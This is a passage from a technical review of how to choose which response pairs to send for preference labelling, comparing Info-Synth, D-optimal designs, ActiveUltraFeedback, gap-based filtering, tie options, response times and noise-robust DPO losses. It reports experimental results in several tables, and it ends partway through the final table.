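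The researchers compared four ways of selecting labels, first in a simulation with 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, then on PRISM with 5,000 labels. In PRISM, they used each fitted reward to choose one of two to four responses to each question, and scored the reward by the average human rating of the chosen responses on the 100-point scale.

| What the method selects | Simulation: error in θ | PRISM: rating of chosen responses |
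|---|---|---|
| Pairs and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 |

In the simulation, selecting pairs accounted for most of the improvement. On PRISM, selecting only pairs did slightly worse than random choice, and it did worse with larger batches. One difference is that the simulated answers followed the assumed model exactly, while PRISM's preferences come from people's ratings. Each PRISM comparison also comes from a single user, so the recorded answers can't show how another group would have judged the same pair.

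Reliability is hard to estimate. For PRISM, Liu and colleagues sorted annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, which gives 308 values of β, one for each group on each topic. They fixed β at 1 for all 14 groups on one topic. Setting the units requires fixing only one value, so fixing all 14 also assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic.

In a further simulation, the reliability estimates used to select pairs and annotators were too high by random amounts, but the method's performance remained stable. The errors varied between annotators and topics. They don't represent the more worrying case in which all annotators are less reliable on near-ties than the model assumes.

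### Info-Synth

Info-Synth, a method from Nadagouda and colleagues, calculates what the best pair would look like, whereas the rules above choose from existing pairs. It also replaces the Bradley–Terry noise with noise whose scale depends on the two items.

**The response model.** Each user has an ideal point w in feature space, and an item's reward falls with its squared distance from w. Call the squared distances of the two items A and B, so that the reward gap is B − A. The user misjudges each squared distance by a random error whose standard deviation is proportional to that distance. With a logistic curve, the probability of preferring the first item is

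p = σ( (B − A) / (η √(A² + B²)) ),

where η sets the overall noise level. The noise scale is η√(A² + B²), which grows as both items move away from what the user wants. With η = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, the model gives these rates:

| Squared distances from the ideal point | First item preferred |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 98.9% |
| 10 and 11 | 66.2% |
| 100 and 101 | 51.8% |

Someone who wants a particular shade of blue can easily choose between two similar blues, but finds it hard to choose between a red and a yellow. The researchers describe very different items as hard to compare, but in their formula a large difference alone doesn't make a comparison hard. If one item lies exactly at the ideal point, the argument of σ is 1/η however far away the other item is, and the answer is almost certain.

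**The best pair.** Info-Synth summarises its current belief about w by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. It then maximises mutual information approximately:

1. Centre the pair on μ. The predicted answer is then 50/50, which makes the entropy of the predicted answer as large as possible.
2. Place the items on opposite sides of μ, along the direction in which w is most uncertain. The true w is then more likely to lie clearly closer to one item.
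3. Search over a single number, the distance r from μ to each item, for the value that would leave the answer most predictable if w were known.

A moderate r is best. If the items are too close together, B − A is small and the answer is close to random. If they are too far apart, both are a long way from w and the noise is much larger than the difference. A rough calculation gives r equal to the square root of the total variance in Σ. With standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 in two directions, r is about 1.12, so the items are about 2.2 apart.

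As answers accumulate and Σ shrinks, the items move closer together. If both standard deviations fall to a tenth of their initial values, the items are 0.22 apart. Under the model, the answers stay just as reliable, because multiplying all distances by the same number leaves p unchanged. This is a strong assumption about people. If annotators can't notice differences below some threshold, Info-Synth will eventually give them pairs of items that look identical.

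**Fixed pools.** When the items are written responses, the method must search for real pairs that resemble the ideal one, because the ideal pair consists of points in feature space rather than text. For features with many dimensions, it ranks pairs by how far their midpoint is from μ and how far their feature difference is from the ideal difference. It then calculates mutual information only for the best-ranked fraction. The ranking gives the midpoint more weight, so it penalizes a pair less for an unsuitable separation than for not being a predicted tie.

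**Synthetic data.** The first experiments averaged results over five simulated users, who each answered 100 questions about items in 4 or 10 dimensions. Info-Synth located the ideal point more accurately than random pairs. It also beat Gauss Search, an earlier method for constructing pairs, when η was 0.1, but the two performed almost equally well when η was 0.001. Gauss Search was at a disadvantage because it was not designed for this noise model. Info-Synth also had an advantage over an exhaustive search of the 124,750 pairs formed from 500 fixed items, because it could place items anywhere.

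These tests involved little noise. In four dimensions with equal uncertainty in each, a typical user answering an Info-Synth question with η = 0.1 would choose the closer item about 99% of the time, far above the 55% at which near-ties become a problem.

The second experiment used recorded human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, with 128 features per summary. The researchers fitted an ideal point for one annotator with 1,874 comparisons, then repeated the test for two others with 1,010 and 837. Calculating mutual information for only 60% or 20% of the pairs gave accuracy comparable to a full search in much less time, although the 20% version sometimes needed a few more labels to reach it. The experiment tests this shortcut but doesn't show whether people's answers really become noisier as summaries get farther from their ideal point.

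The third experiment tuned three settings that control how a simulated wheeled robot corrects its course. A program compared pairs of runs by how far the robot strayed from its path, and its answers were more random when the runs were similar. Info-Synth reached the lowest tracking error in every scenario, including a sharp turn and a start with the robot pointing 45 degrees off course. An active search over sampled candidates came second and sometimes matched it, while random settings did worst. Info-Synth assumes that noise depends on the distances in its model, but the program's noise depended on the difference in tracking error, so the method can work when its noise model is wrong.

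People labeled only the summary pairs, and they did so long before the experiment. No human annotator answered a question that Info-Synth constructed, so its central claim, that such questions are easier to answer reliably, still needs testing.

### How far the chosen pairs move from near-ties

The running example allows a comparison of the rules that score existing pairs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

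| Rule | Near-duplicate | Trade-off | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | 0.495 | 0.497 | 0.263 |
| AMPLe, with an error rate of 10% | 0.227 | 0.437 | 0.118 |
| Mutual information | 0.007 | 0.134 | 0.078 |
| GURO | 0.050 | 0.248 | 0.105 |
| Dual selection, annotator with β = 2 | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.068 |
| Mutual information, with the noise scale doubled on trade-offs | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.078 |

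Every rule except the last chooses the trade-off, which is a near-tie. AMPLe, mutual information and GURO differ from volume removal mainly in which near-tie they choose, because they score near-duplicates much lower. BAL-PM also spreads its choices over more prompts, but this doesn't make it more likely to choose clear pairs. When a very reliable annotator is available, the trade-off's score rises to about ten times the clear pair's.

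Only the version that includes extra noise on trade-offs in its noise model selects the clear pair. Both rows use the same formula for mutual information, so the change comes from the noise model. A team that suspects excess noise on near-ties therefore gains little by adopting mutual information unless it also estimates that noise.

Early in learning, many pairs are predicted ties only because θ is still poorly estimated. Suppose plausible gaps on a pair have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The true gap is then typically about 3.4 in size, and 97% of annotators agree on the better response. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.5, the typical gap is 0.34 and only 58% agree. Most pairs that still look like ties at that stage are ties, so a rule that began with easy questions gradually moves on to hard ones. Info-Synth does the same, since it centres every pair on its current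 estimate and brings the two items closer together as the estimate improves.

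## Selection rules that seek a clear difference in quality

Info-Synth and similar rules need a model of how people make mistakes. A team without one can instead choose pairs whose responses clearly differ in quality. Labels on such pairs are rarely wrong, though under the Bradley–Terry model they often carry less information.

### Moderate gaps and spread in feature space

*Reviving The Classics* applies weighted D-optimal design to the last layer of a reward model. It recommends pairs with moderate differences in reward, because comparing very unequal items reveals little about either one, as when a chess champion plays a beginner.

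One version of the method scores a batch of pairs by the determinant of the batch's information matrix, and another also includes the information from earlier labels. For a given difference in features between two responses, the score favours near-ties. Pairs with moderate reward gaps can still score highest, because larger feature differences raise the score and tend to come with larger differences in reward.

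Checking every possible batch would take too long, so the method uses a shortcut. It starts with the whole pool and calculates how much the determinant would fall if one pair counted slightly less. That fall is proportional to

p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z,

where M is the information matrix of the whole pool. The pairs with the largest values form the batch. Because the shortcut scores each pair separately, two almost identical pairs can both enter the same batch. This may be one reason the method worked better with smaller batches.

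The paper compares eight strategies, including entropy sampling, unweighted D-optimal design, a mutual-information rule for batches, and "maximum difference", which picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap. Language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote ten responses to each prompt, and existing reward models, not people, supplied all the labels. The paper tested how well each fitted reward ranked 500 new responses to a prompt and picked the best one.

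For fitting a reward, both versions of weighted D-optimal design gave better and more stable results than the other strategies, including maximum difference, which chooses the pairs with the largest predicted gap. All strategies improved when they could compare responses to different prompts, and entropy sampling improved most. Responses to different prompts probably differ more in their features, so fewer of the near-ties that entropy sampling picks are near-duplicates.

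### How ActiveUltraFeedback picks a pair

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, deliberately look for large gaps. Their system handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty language models each write a response to every prompt.
2. An ensemble of small networks estimates the reward of each response. The average is the estimate, and a multiple of the standard deviation on either side gives a range of plausible rewards.
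3. A selection rule picks two responses to each prompt.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better.
5. The ensemble trains again on the labels collected so far.

The researchers propose two rules for the third step. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the top of one response's reward range minus the bottom of the other's. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward from each response's range and takes the response with the highest draw, then draws again and takes the response with the lowest.

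They compare these with existing rules. InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest confidence interval. Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) also draws twice, but takes the highest-scoring response both times.

Suppose a prompt has four responses with these plausible rewards:

| Response | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
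| D | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The rules then choose different pairs:

| Rule | Pair | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | A and C | 2.0 |
| DRTS | A and D (54% of the time) | 2.5 |
| InfoMax | C and D | 0.5 |
| DTS | A and B | 0.2 |

DeltaUCB picks C rather than D as the weaker response because C's reward could be as low as −0.5, which makes the optimistic gap 3.7. In effect, DeltaUCB adds the uncertainty to the estimated gap, while Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the gap from the uncertainty. Both rules therefore favour uncertain pairs, but DeltaUCB also favours large gaps, whereas the greedy rule favours small ones.

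### Results with an AI judge

A language model, Qwen 3 235B, supplied all the labels for ActiveUltraFeedback. It scored each response separately from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average was labelled the better one. Each response's score was fixed, so the model could be wrong about a near-tie, but its label for a given pair would not vary randomly as people's answers do.

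Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model on the labelled pairs and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also used the pairs to train a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO score averages four tests, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The table shows gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

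| Rule | Average gap in judge's score | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Strong evidence favours large quality gaps for DPO. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. The winning responses were about equally good under DTS and DRTS, with average scores of 4.86 and 4.75, so the benefit seems to come from the weaker losing responses. Much of the gain comes from the chat test, but DRTS and DeltaUCB still beat random selection without it, with average gains of 0.083 and 0.067 compared with 0.036.

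The reward model results are less convincing. Across five random seeds, the average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, almost the same as the 0.278 from a single run with random pairs. The higher figures in the table come from single runs after a search for each rule's best settings, a search that random selection did not need. DTS did clearly worse than random selection, so very small gaps between strong responses may harm reward models too, though InfoMax also chose fairly small gaps and did no worse than random selection.

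Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps help because they provide a less noisy training signal. This judge's answers did not vary, so any noise would have to come from consistent mistakes. The training method also matters, since DTS and random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only with large datasets.

### Delta learning

DRTS and DeltaUCB draw on a result from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that a language model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

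One experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. The starting model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training to prefer three headings over two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it close to the starting model's, at 6.1. The model had learned which direction was preferred, but not to stay near the number of headings in the examples.

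Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, in which a student learns to prefer a better teacher's answers to a worse teacher's. Even if both teachers are poor, the difference between their weights points partly towards the true weights. With many features, the teachers' errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's, so a limited amount of training improves the student.

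To measure how the size of the gap affects training, the researchers used seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of models, always labelling the larger model's response as better. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. DPO results improved as the difference between two models' average scores rose to about 0.55, then levelled off. The two datasets that paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models made the trained model worse than it was before training.

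Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO made good responses less likely in those two cases because both responses in each pair were much better than the trained model's own. Label errors could also have contributed. In their best dataset, which paired a 3-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Agreement is probably lower for two models of similar quality, so the datasets with smaller gaps probably had noisier labels too. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a small gap from the effect of wrong labels.

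A large quality gap does not guarantee a good reward model. Melikidze and colleagues tested a version of this method that always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It had the best DPO gain of all their methods, 0.137, but its reward model gain was only 0.100, far below that of random selection. Pairs from the same two models probably all differ in similar ways, so they provide little information about many of the features that a reward model must weigh.

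### Studies that select pairs after labelling

Another group of studies starts from pairs that already have labels and asks which ones to keep for training. Several of them measure the gap with DPO's implicit reward,

β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that a language model writes response y before DPO training, π(y | x) is the probability afterwards, and β is a constant. The implicit reward is high if training has made the response more likely.

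Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, subtract the losing response's implicit reward from the winning response's and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest result. They tested this on four datasets, one of them labelled by people. Training on these pairs instead of a random 10% raised reward model accuracy by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points and the DPO-trained model's length-adjusted win rate by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

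These gains do not show that near-ties are useful, because pairs are ranked by the signed gap rather than its absolute size. A pair with a gap of −3, where the selecting model strongly disagrees with the label, ranks ahead of a pair with a gap of zero. If the selecting model disagrees with a quarter of the labels, the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps are all strong disagreements. Qi and colleagues justify selecting small gaps by showing that they produce larger training updates, but strongly negative gaps produce the largest updates.

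Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, tested large, near-zero and negative gaps separately. They calculated the gap from both a separate reward model and the implicit reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs of each kind, and GPT-4 judged the trained model's responses. People had labelled the summaries and dialogues, and a model had scored the responses in UltraFeedback.

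| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model: largest gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit reward: largest gap | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit reward: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit reward: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

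Selecting pairs with near-zero gaps gave win rates 3 to 10 points below random selection in all six comparisons. Selecting pairs with large gaps beat random selection in four of the six. Deng and colleagues then combined the two measures, giving a pair a low score if either showed a small or negative gap. This worked more consistently, with win rates of 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7%.

Deng and colleagues explain the result partly by the way label noise shrinks the fitted weights. Choosing pairs with large gaps makes the weights larger again, partly because it discards dissenting labels. Suppose 100 pairs each have a true gap of 2, so that 88 labels favour the better response and 12 favour the worse one. A filter that keeps only large positive gaps removes the 12. A Bradley–Terry fit to the remaining labels, which all agree, would make the estimated gap as large as it could. They acknowledge that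 training then needs a penalty on large weights or early stopping.

### How much of the conflict remains

| Study | Source of labels | When the gap was measured | Result for small gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | AI judge | Before labelling | Worse than random for DPO, mixed for reward models |
| Geng and colleagues | Model size | Averaged over each pair of models | Smaller gains, and harm in two cases |
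| Qi and colleagues | People for one dataset, automatic scoring for three | After labelling | Lowest values, including negative ones, beat random |
| Deng and colleagues | People for two datasets, a model for one | After labelling | Near zero worse than random, negative much worse |

Neither the source of the labels nor model size explains the disagreement. Qi et al. and Deng et al. each got the same overall result with human labels as with automatic ones. Qi et al., Geng et al., and Melikidze et al. all started their main DPO experiments from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3 8B SFT.

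How much training a model has already had may matter more than its size. Deng and colleagues also tested choosing pairs whose responses were very similar in content. For a Llama 3 8B model with only basic instruction training, training on these pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate 1.6 points above random selection on one dataset and 0.5 points below on another. For the more fully trained version of the same model, the win rate was 5.5 and 3.4 points above random selection. Their combined rule did better than choosing similar pairs in all four cases.

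Much of the conflict arises because papers use "gap" to mean different things. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, report that implicit rewards and separate reward models often contradict each other on the same data. They score a pair by how far the language model's implicit gap falls short of the reward model's gap. This favors pairs to which the reward model gives clearly different scores and whose difference the language model has not yet learned. Such pairs have small implicit gaps but are not near-ties in quality, which could reconcile the results of Qi and colleagues with those of Melikidze and colleagues.

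The conflict over negative implicit gaps is harder to resolve. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues found that selecting such pairs first beat random selection, while Deng and colleagues found that selecting the most negative pairs cut the win rate from 82.9% to 37.0%. One difference is the model used to measure the gap. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a negative gap means the label conflicts with the usual pattern there and may well be an error. Qi and colleagues used a larger model trained elsewhere, so a negative gap may also arise because the model learned different preferences. They also kept about three times as many pairs, so their selection was less extreme.

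Studies that select pairs after labelling are of limited use to a team that still has to buy its labels. Their filters save training time but not annotation costs, and they can discard dissenting labels, which a rule applied before labelling cannot do. Among the large-gap experiments, only ActiveUltraFeedback and the maximum-difference rule chose individual pairs before labelling. Large gaps clearly helped DPO but brought no reliable advantage for reward models. Neither experiment used human annotators, whose random errors on near-ties are the main reason to avoid such pairs.

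### Choosing pairs for the final language model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs by how much their labels should improve the language model after DPO. They measure its quality by the average reward of its responses, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The shortfall from the best achievable value is at most a constant times

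tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of labels and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a linear model, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the chosen pairs, up to a constant, and I is the covariance of the features among the best model's responses to the same prompt. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other way of learning from the same pairs could do better by more than a constant factor.

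The matrix I gives more weight to features on which the language model's responses vary. Suppose its responses vary twice as much in accuracy as in clarity, measured by standard deviation, and every available pair differs by 1 in only one of the two. If w is the share of labels on accuracy pairs, the trace is proportional to

1/w + 0.25/(1 − w).

This is smallest when w is two thirds. An equal split, the D-optimal choice here, would need about 11% more labels to reach the same bound.

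The best final model is unknown when the team chooses pairs, so the practical version calculates I from the starting model. Han and colleagues prove that this substitution loses little if the two models are close. The team can then send all the pairs to annotators in one batch.

The criterion neither favours nor penalises near-ties as such. Like the unweighted designs described earlier, it omits the p(1 − p) weight for a linear model, so it penalises near-duplicates but not trade-offs. The constants in the two bounds hide how the quality gap affects the information a label gives.

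The design also does not account for excess noise. The proofs assume that every label follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same noise scale. If labels on trade-off pairs were noisier, the design would still give those pairs the same share of the budget.

In simulations with 12 features, the shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with the D-optimal method of Mukherjee and colleagues. Han and colleagues then tested their method on IMDb film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one test, they chose 175 prompts from a set of 1,000, each with two responses. In another, they chose one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both tests, the trained model balanced positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model better than a model trained on arbitrarily chosen pairs.

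The other experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which has human labels. Han and colleagues selected 80,400 or 96,480 of its 160,800 pairs and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4.1 compared the model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The selected pairs led to a higher win rate than the same number of arbitrary pairs, for both selection sizes and all three settings for randomness in the model's output. The experiment did not compare the method with uncertainty sampling or weighted D-optimal design, so it is unclear whether considering the reward gap would have improved the selection.

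## Repeated votes, tie options and noise-aware training

A team that keeps near-ties in its data can ask more people about each one or record more than a simple choice between the two options. It can also give doubtful labels less weight in training.

### What a majority costs

The number of votes needed for the majority to favour the better response with about 90% probability rises steeply as the gap in quality between the two responses shrinks.

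| Annotators who prefer the better response | Reward gap | Votes needed | Cost at $1.30 a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.0 | 1 to 3 | $1.30 to $3.90 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 5 to 7 | $6.50 to $9.10 |
| 60% | 0.4 | about 40 | $52 |
| 55% | 0.2 | about 160 | $208 |

On the 75% pair, a majority of five is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of seven 92.9%.

The team can save votes by stopping as soon as one response leads by a fixed number of votes. On the 75% pair, a lead of two identifies the better response 90% of the time and takes 3.2 votes on average. On the 55% pair, the same accuracy requires a lead of 11, which takes 88 votes on average. But the team doesn't know in advance which kind of pair it has, and a lead of two on the 55% pair identifies the better response only 60% of the time.

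### When repeats are worth buying

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, each label adds p(1 − p)zzᵀ to the information matrix, whether or not anyone has labelled the pair before. So 160 votes on one pair narrow the estimate of θ exactly as much as single votes on 160 pairs with the same feature difference. New pairs usually narrow it more, because their feature differences vary and cover more directions of θ.

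A team that collects repeated votes should train on every vote rather than on the majority label. Five votes on the 75% pair carry a Fisher information of 0.94 about the gap, while their majority label carries 0.42. Majority labels also distort the gaps. The majority of five votes on this pair is right 89.6% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority labels would estimate a gap of 2.2 when the true gap is 1.1. If every pair had five votes, this would roughly double all the gaps and leave their order mostly intact. But if the team keeps adding votes to close pairs until each label reaches 90% confidence, a pair with a gap of 0.2 will also appear to have a gap of 2.2.

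Repeats make more sense when someone will treat the label as final, as in a test set for comparing reward models. They also reveal how noisy the labels are, and repeats by the same person show how much of the disagreement is persistent. Saravanan and colleagues derived how many answers about a single pair would guarantee a correct diagnosis of random noise, stable disagreement or hidden ties. With their simulation's settings and 95% confidence, the worst case is about 570 answers with a tie option, 9,100 repeated questions and 36,000 ordinary labels. In the simulation itself, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 answers of each other kind were enough. That is still far too many for one pair, so a team would do better to estimate averages over many pairs.

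### A tie option

The Rao–Kupper model, in which annotators report a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold τ, gives each of three answers a probability:

P(first) = σ(Δ − τ),

P(second) = σ(−Δ − τ),

P(tie) = 1 − P(first) − P(second).

The fitted θ and τ are the values that make all the recorded answers, including ties, most probable. The table shows the Fisher information in one answer when τ is known to be 1.

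| Reward gap Δ | Forced choice, with a coin toss for ties | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.154 | 0.287 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.045 |

The tie option nearly doubles the information at every gap. The benefit is smaller if annotators who have to choose can act on even a slight difference instead of picking at random. In that case, the information from a forced choice at a gap of 0.2 is 0.248, and the tie option adds only 16%.

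Many training methods discard ties, which led Khorasani and colleagues to drop 22% of the HelpSteer2 training pairs and 6% of those in HelpSteer3. Under the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1, discarding ties loses almost half of the answers collected at a gap of 0.2. The remaining answers favour the better response 57.3% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry fit to them estimates the gap as 0.29, an overestimate of 46%. At a gap of 4 the overestimate is only 24%, so discarding ties makes small gaps look too large relative to big ones.

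The best evidence that a tie option speeds up learning comes from robot simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, in which artificial users followed a tie model exactly. Real annotators might also press "tie" to avoid a difficult comparison, which would make a tie weaker evidence about the difference in quality between the two responses. Offering the option adds almost no work, since annotators have to read both responses anyway.

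### Stated strength

Suppose the annotator perceives the true gap plus a random error with a standard logistic distribution, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the team could record that perceived difference exactly, each answer would provide 1/3 unit of information at every gap. A plain choice provides 0.248 units at a gap of 0.2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Compared with a plain choice, a strength scale can therefore provide at most 35% more information on the near-tie and up to 19 times as much on the very clear pair.

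To use a strength scale fully, the model needs the cutpoints at which annotators move from one category to the next. The probability of "slightly better", for example, is the probability that the perceived difference falls between two cutpoints. Khorasani and colleagues write out this likelihood but train with a simpler loss, which subtracts a margin from the predicted gap. The margin is larger for stronger stated preferences, so the model has to separate those responses further. On 800 prompts, a model with 1 billion parameters trained with margins alone won 50.6% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and one with 8 billion won 54.8%. Only the result for the larger model was clearly above 50%.

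Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid rating scales by asking which of two preferences is stronger. They then use the predicted gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. They paired 5,000 preferences at random and had GPT-4.1 compare the two in each pair. The trained model won 62.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while a model whose margins came from numerical scores won 56.9%. People would be slow to answer such questions, because each involves two prompts and four responses.

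### Response times

The diffusion model described earlier predicts that people take longer over close choices. If the barriers are at a and −a, the expected decision time is

(a/Δ) tanh(aΔ),

which approaches a² as the gap approaches zero. With a = ½, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1. For this model, the information in a choice and its decision time together equals the expected decision time, so the last column of the table gives both.

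| Reward gap Δ | Information in the choice | Information in the choice and its time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.121 |

Recording how long an answer takes adds less than 1% to its information at a gap of 0.2, but makes it almost seven times as informative at a gap of 4. A near-unanimous vote leaves it unclear whether a preference is strong or very strong, and response times help distinguish the two. Timing makes clear pairs more attractive to label without making near-ties less informative.

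*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* turns this into a simple estimator. With the two answers coded as 1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals Δ/a, so ordinary linear regression can estimate θ up to scale. The paper fitted the diffusion model to people in three datasets of choices and response times, then simulated their answers. On all three datasets, using response times led to fewer mistakes in finding each person's favourite option.

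In the same simulations, each method had a fixed amount of time, and a design that favoured close pairs did worse than one that ignored the gap. The paper suggests that slow answers on close pairs may yield less information per second. In its own model, however, the information in a choice per unit of decision time is 2aΔ/sinh(2aΔ), which is highest at a tie. With a = ½, it is 0.99 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.55 at a gap of 2. For pairs with equal feature differences, slowness alone can't explain the result. A more likely cause is that the design relied on a rough estimate of θ to identify close pairs. In a separate test with the true θ and 50 questions per method, the same design did better than the one that ignored the gap when preferences were moderately strong.

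Response times may also help when annotators disagree. Suppose half of them see a gap of 3 and the other half a gap of −1. The average gap is 1, but only 61% choose the first response, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.45. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can be used to recover the average preference without knowing who gave which answer, provided that all annotators have the same barrier height. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new kind of person from a few example answers. It proves that choices alone are not enough for this in general, and that adding response times removes this limitation.

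Recording how long annotators take to choose requires no extra effort from them, although standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include these times. Interpreting the times is harder, because the estimator assumes that annotators take equally long to read every pair, but long responses take longer to read. Crowdworkers may also pause to do something else.

### Losses that discount doubtful labels

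Let p̂ be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded label. The ordinary loss is −log p̂, and the label pulls on the estimate with a force of 1 − p̂. If annotators flip every label with the same probability ε, the correct loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p̂ + ε(1 − p̂)].

Two common corrections for DPO approximate this loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) averages the losses for the recorded and reversed labels, with weights 1 − ε and ε. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts part of the reversed label's loss, so that the effects of flipped labels cancel out on average. Here is the pull of one label under each loss when ε is 10%.

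| Loss | Model agrees (p̂ = 95%) | Near-tie (p̂ = 55%) | Model contradicts (p̂ = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| cDPO | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| rDPO | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Correct loss | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Only the correct loss strongly discounts a label that conflicts with a confident model prediction, but it reduces the influence of a near-tie label by less than a fifth.

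**A flip rate for each pair.** *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the constant ε with a rate that varies between pairs. Its method, FA-DPO, uses a flip model to predict this rate from the responses' length, their probability under the language model and the size of the implicit reward gap. Training alternates between the flip model and the language model. A label with a predicted flip rate of 50% has no effect on the language model, and a label with a higher rate trains it toward the response the label rejected. FA-DPO learns the right preferences if the flip model is correct, but a higher flip rate and a smaller gap can have the same effect on the votes for a single pair.

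**A weight for each label.** *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each label a reliability w and uses

w p̂ + (1 − w)(1 − p̂)

as the probability of that label. A weight of 1 trusts the label, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set cutoff. On a near-tie, the model can't contradict either answer strongly, so the label keeps its full weight. The method, RW-DPO, therefore targets plain errors on clear pairs and does nothing about random answers on close ones.

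Its simulations fit this description. With flips placed at random, RW-DPO reduced the relative error in θ from 0.632 to 0.381, but the error in the direction of θ fell only from 0.383 to 0.378. Most of the improvement was in the size of θ, which doesn't affect rankings. When flips fell only on pairs with a gap of at least 3.5, the direction error dropped from 0.150 to 0.092.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or tied, and mixes three losses according to how likely each state seems. The loss for ties pushes the predicted gap towards zero. PLC-DPO estimates the state by comparing a pair's predicted gap with a running average of recent gaps, so a pair looks most like a tie when its gap is close to that average, which isn't necessarily zero. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO,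 compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

The RW-DPO paper compared these methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 preferences, some with randomly flipped labels. The table gives each method's win rate against DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
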